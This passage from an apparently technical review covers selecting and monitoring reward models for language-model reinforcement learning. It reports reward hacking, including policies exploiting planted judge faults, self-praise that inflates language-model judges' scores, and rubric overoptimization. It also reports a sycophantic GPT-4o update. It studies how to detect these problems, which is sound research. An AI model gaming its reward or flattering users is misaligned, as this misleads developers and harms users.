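| Score the policy with a separate judge during training | Good for rubric rewards, though mostly measured by language models |
| Track answer length and KL divergence | Developers' reports, no controlled comparison |
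| Have people review answers regularly | One well-documented failure |
| Update the reward model as the policy changes | Small gains in a few experiments |

### Checkpoint or recipe

A general benchmark is a good way to shortlist reward models for best-of-N selection. When filtering training data, the reward model also picks among finished answers, but a policy then learns from those picks. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, four reward models with RewardBench scores above 90 selected pairs that did not visibly improve the policy. A cautious developer would therefore train a small policy on a sample of each candidate reward model's selections before filtering a whole dataset.

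For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a new reward model from the policy or a closely related model, using the top reward model's preference data and settings instead of its checkpoint. Combining two preference datasets gave higher benchmark scores than either one alone for every starting model they tried. Training for two epochs (passes through the data) instead of the standard one also helped in some cases.

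A developer who copies the data should also add preference pairs for the prompts the policy will train on. Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs led to weaker policies than those also trained on the Tulu pairs.

Nvidia did not match lineages for one of its open models. It pre-trained the policy itself but used a generative reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The two are still somewhat related, because the policy had learned from chat answers written partly by the same Qwen model. The lineage finding also comes from scalar reward models and may not apply to generative ones. Nvidia reports no comparison with a matching reward model, so its choice shows only that a mismatch can work.

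### A test on one's own prompts

A local test starts with prompts from the planned training set. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, people choose the better one without knowing which reward models will be tested, and every candidate model then scores the same pairs. Earlier experiments support using training prompts more clearly than using the policy's own answers, which helped little in Wen and colleagues' PPO runs. But the policy's answers are easy to produce, and scoring them also shows how widely each candidate's scores vary and whether it favors longer answers.

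*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a test of this kind. For open-ended tasks, several annotators chose blindly between answers, and the team adjusted the reward model's criteria and prompt to match their choices. For questions with known answers, the team built a second human-labeled set focused on cases that simple checking programs got wrong.

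MiniMax also compared best-of-N accuracy with pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of N answers is correct. Suppose a random answer is right 50% of the time, the answer the reward model picks is right 70% of the time, and pass@N is 80%. The reward model then gains 20 of the 30 percentage points that perfect selection would gain. This test needs no new human labels, but it works only where correct answers are known.

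### How many pairs to label

Suppose one reward model is right on 75% of pairs and another on 70%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If each model judges its own independent sample, the number of pairs per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The pairs should come from about 1,250 different prompts, since pairs from the same prompt are not independent.

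It is cheaper to let both models judge the same pairs, as with JudgeBench. If d is the share of pairs that only one of the models gets right, the number needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.05²

| Share of pairs on which only one model is right | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 40% (as expected if their errors are unrelated) | 1,250 |
| 20% | 630 |
| 10% | 310 |

Even in the first row, the developer labels 1,250 pairs in total instead of 2,500. Reward models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so the lower rows may be closer to a typical comparison.

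Wrong labels increase the number of pairs needed. If a labeler is right 84% of the time, as the InstructGPT agreement rate implies, true accuracies of 75% and 70% appear as 67.0% and 63.6%. The requirement for separate samples then rises from 1,250 pairs to about 3,100. Using the majority vote of three labelers lowers it to about 1,800 pairs but takes 5,400 judgments instead of 3,100. If labelers' errors are independent, labeling more pairs once is therefore better for comparing two reward models than labeling fewer pairs three times. A small sample with repeated labels is still useful for estimating how often labelers are right.

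With ten candidates, the winner's score will probably be too high because it partly reflects luck. Scoring the winner again on a second sample gives a fairer estimate. Even a reliable 5-point lead may not produce a better policy, as the nine matching reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment showed. The local test is therefore mainly for eliminating weak candidates.

### How long a pilot run should be

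A pilot run trains the policy briefly with each shortlisted reward model and then compares the resulting policies. It can reveal only those serious problems that appear before the run ends.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in a judge to see when a policy would start exploiting them. The judge's score rose by 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit this bonus in six of eight training runs. Exploitation began at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another, and a 100-step pilot would have caught only two of the six cases.

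Exploitation tended to begin sooner when the feature was more common in good answers early in training. In the two runs where it began last, the odds that a successful answer had the feature were little more than half the odds for an unsuccessful one. In two of the three runs where it began earliest, the odds were slightly higher for successful answers. This is probably because training at first reinforces the feature along with the good answers that contain it. Developers could check suspected cues in the same way during the first few dozen steps, although the pattern comes from only six runs with an artificial bonus.

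Pilot results also vary from run to run. Two nearly identical reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment produced policies 0.8 points apart, so a gap of that size isn't enough reason to choose one finalist over another.

### A separate judge during training

The reward usually keeps rising when a policy exploits it, so developers need a measure that the policy isn't trained on. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) tested a second judge while training Qwen3-8B with rubric rewards. GPT-4o mini provided the reward, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts. Sonnet, the stronger judge, cost 20 times as much per token, so it was too expensive to score every training answer but affordable for regular checks.

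On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. Returning to the best checkpoint would have preserved about 21.5 points, and stopping soon after the peak could have avoided most of the remaining computation. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% from step 400 to step 600, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising. These gains may be slightly overstated because the same scores are used to choose the checkpoint and to measure the benefit.

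*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline when training on medical tasks, also with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. The policy's score on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by physicians, rose until step 200 and had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising when training ended.

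The separate judge can share the training judge's faults. In the experiment with planted faults, a policy that learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena Hard, which uses a language model as its judge, while the policy trained without the bonus for self-praise scored 8.5. On a strict test of instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 and the other policy scored 33.3. Using a judge from a different model family reduces this risk, and adding a test with checkable answers reduces it further.

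Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric, sample ten answers to each prompt, and compare the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. A shrinking gap means the policy has learned to answer as it would if given the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of three strong models gave the policy its highest score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop the runs with the weak judge. The method works only with written criteria, and the team trained each configuration only once.

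### Length, drift and a stopping rule

Answer length is the easiest sign to track. MiniMax found that its generative reward model preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of their reasoning. It tried more varied training data, adversarial examples and changes to the model, but these and its offline tests often failed to keep the bias from affecting reinforcement learning. The team therefore watched for answers that got longer without solving more tasks, and recalibrated the reward model when they did. *MiniMax-M1* doesn't report how much the monitoring improved the policy.

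A policy can produce longer outputs without exploiting the reward model. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, most of the growth was in the policy's private reasoning, which was not part of the reward model's input. Developers should measure the length of the reasoning and the final answer separately.

KL divergence is also easy to track, but the safe limit differs between reward models. A developer could record the divergence at which the separate judge's score peaked in a pilot and treat it as a warning level in the main run. Gao and colleagues found that scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of two sizes, which partly supports reusing the limit for a larger policy with the same reward model.

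It helps to set a stopping rule before training, because a rising reward can make it tempting to continue. One possible rule is to stop if the separate judge's score is below its best value by more than the margin of error for two checks in a row, and then return to the best checkpoint. For a win rate near 50% on 300 prompts, that margin is about ±6 points. Confirming a slow decline would take more prompts or more checks. The cited experiments did not test this rule.

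### Human review and fresh labels

The case for regular human review comes mainly from a failure at OpenAI. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update's changes had each looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

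OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. One case can't show how often such doubts are justified, and these testers saw the model after training. Still, the case gives developers reason to have people read samples during training and to test the combined reward as well as its parts.

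The evidence for updating a reward model during training is limited. The gains in *RLAnything* were modest and relied on automatic labels. With human labels, a sensible approach is to collect new comparisons whenever the policy's answers have changed noticeably, and hold some out to test whether the reward model's accuracy has fallen. How much this helps probably depends on how quickly the policy changes.

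### DPO and verifiable rewards

DPO does not need a separate reward model, but it still depends on the quality of the preference pairs. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the best PPO policy scored only 0.4 points higher than a DPO policy trained on the same preference data, which is weak evidence that a reward model was worth the extra work.

A developer who uses DPO should check a sample of the labels and check whether the answers in the pairs resemble what the policy now writes. If a reward model chose the pairs, the developer should test that model too. DPO policies can also overoptimize, so a separate judge is still useful during training.

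Developers who use verifiable rewards have to test the checker that assigns them. MiniMax found rule-based checkers unreliable for factual questions whose answers can take several forms, so it used a generative reward model to compare each answer with the known one. This brings back a learned model, although judging whether two answers mean the same thing is easier than judging overall quality. MiniMax also removed true-or-false questions from its mathematics data because a policy can get them right by guessing.

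A checker can be completely accurate and still test too little. In one of Nvidia's training tasks, the policy had to summarize a document in a specified data format. The checker gave full reward for a correct format, regardless of the summary's content. Nvidia also found that training on a single type of task often caused lasting damage to other skills. Developers therefore need to test whatever the checker doesn't, including performance on tasks outside the training set.

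### Rubrics and their failures

A rubric, or list of written criteria, makes the reward for an open-ended task easier to inspect, but the judge may misapply a criterion and the rubric may omit an important one.

The judge can make many errors. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of the three strong judges on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. Mahmoud and colleagues also examined the criteria that GPT-4o mini newly counted as met during training. The share of these that all three strong judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training judge, the equivalent share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

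The 53,447 mistakes collected fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another failure, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or general safety advice even though the required content is missing.

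A better judge can't correct an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three strong judges preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubric, they rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

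About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% for being correct or avoiding a fault. A policy could therefore gain reward by adding claims, including false ones. The link between the weights and the decline is a correlation, and the judges without a rubric may simply have disliked long answers. These judges also rated accuracy lower, which makes that explanation less likely, but doctors would have to compare the answers to settle it. Until then, developers should compare policies with and without the rubric.

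Yang and colleagues tried ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy could not rely on any one of them. All answers to the same prompt were scored on the same criteria, which kept their scores comparable. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by 0.7 to 7.0 points in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. But scores still declined from their peaks, so a stopping rule is still needed. On science questions, the ordinary run's best checkpoint scored 67.5%, while the best run with this method averaged 57.4% late in training.

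Automatically written rubrics can also make a judge less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-8B write criteria for each prompt before seeing the answers. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, excluding Ties, fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly changed, scoring 68.3% without rubrics and 68.7% with them. When another model classified a sample of Qwen's failures, the most common problems were missing criteria (34%) and unsuitable or overly rigid ones (24%).

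The team instead developed one set of instructions for each domain from 100 labeled examples. These instructions raised Qwen's accuracy to 70.5%, but over a third of the gain came from the Safety domain, where the correct answer always declines at least part of the request. A judge can learn that convention from a few examples without getting better at judging real safety questions. A developer could use the same method with examples from the local test, then measure accuracy on pairs from a different source.

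### What developers disclose

The most useful disclosure is MiniMax's admission that its offline tests often failed to prevent length bias in training. MiniMax describes how it built its human-labeled tests but doesn't report accuracy figures for them or the gap between best-of-N and pass@N. Readers can therefore copy the method but can't compare results.

Nvidia reveals more about its reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* names the reward model's starting model and training data, gives its training formula, and plots its accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test during training. All three scores rose steadily, but they do not show whether later versions of the reward model trained better policies.

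The report's reward model compares answers to a prompt in pairs. Comparing every pair of 16 answers would take 120 comparisons, so Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16. Each answer was judged once in first position and once in second, to reduce the effect of any preference for either position. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another Nvidia report, uses a reward model built in the same way but compares every pair to get a better training signal. It also adjusts the reward for length and gives a bonus to short answers that are good enough.

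DeepSeek's current method makes it harder to trace a reward's effect. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trains specialist models with reinforcement learning, then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of them on answers that the single model generates. A fault that a specialist learned from its reward could pass into the final model at this stage, even though no reward model scores the answers. Developers who use this method need to test the specialists individually before combining them.

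OpenAI is unusually open about its review process and its decision to overrule its testers, but its account of the GPT-4o failure includes no accuracy figure, test set or weight for any of the reward signals involved. The company promises better offline tests and says behavior problems can now block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.
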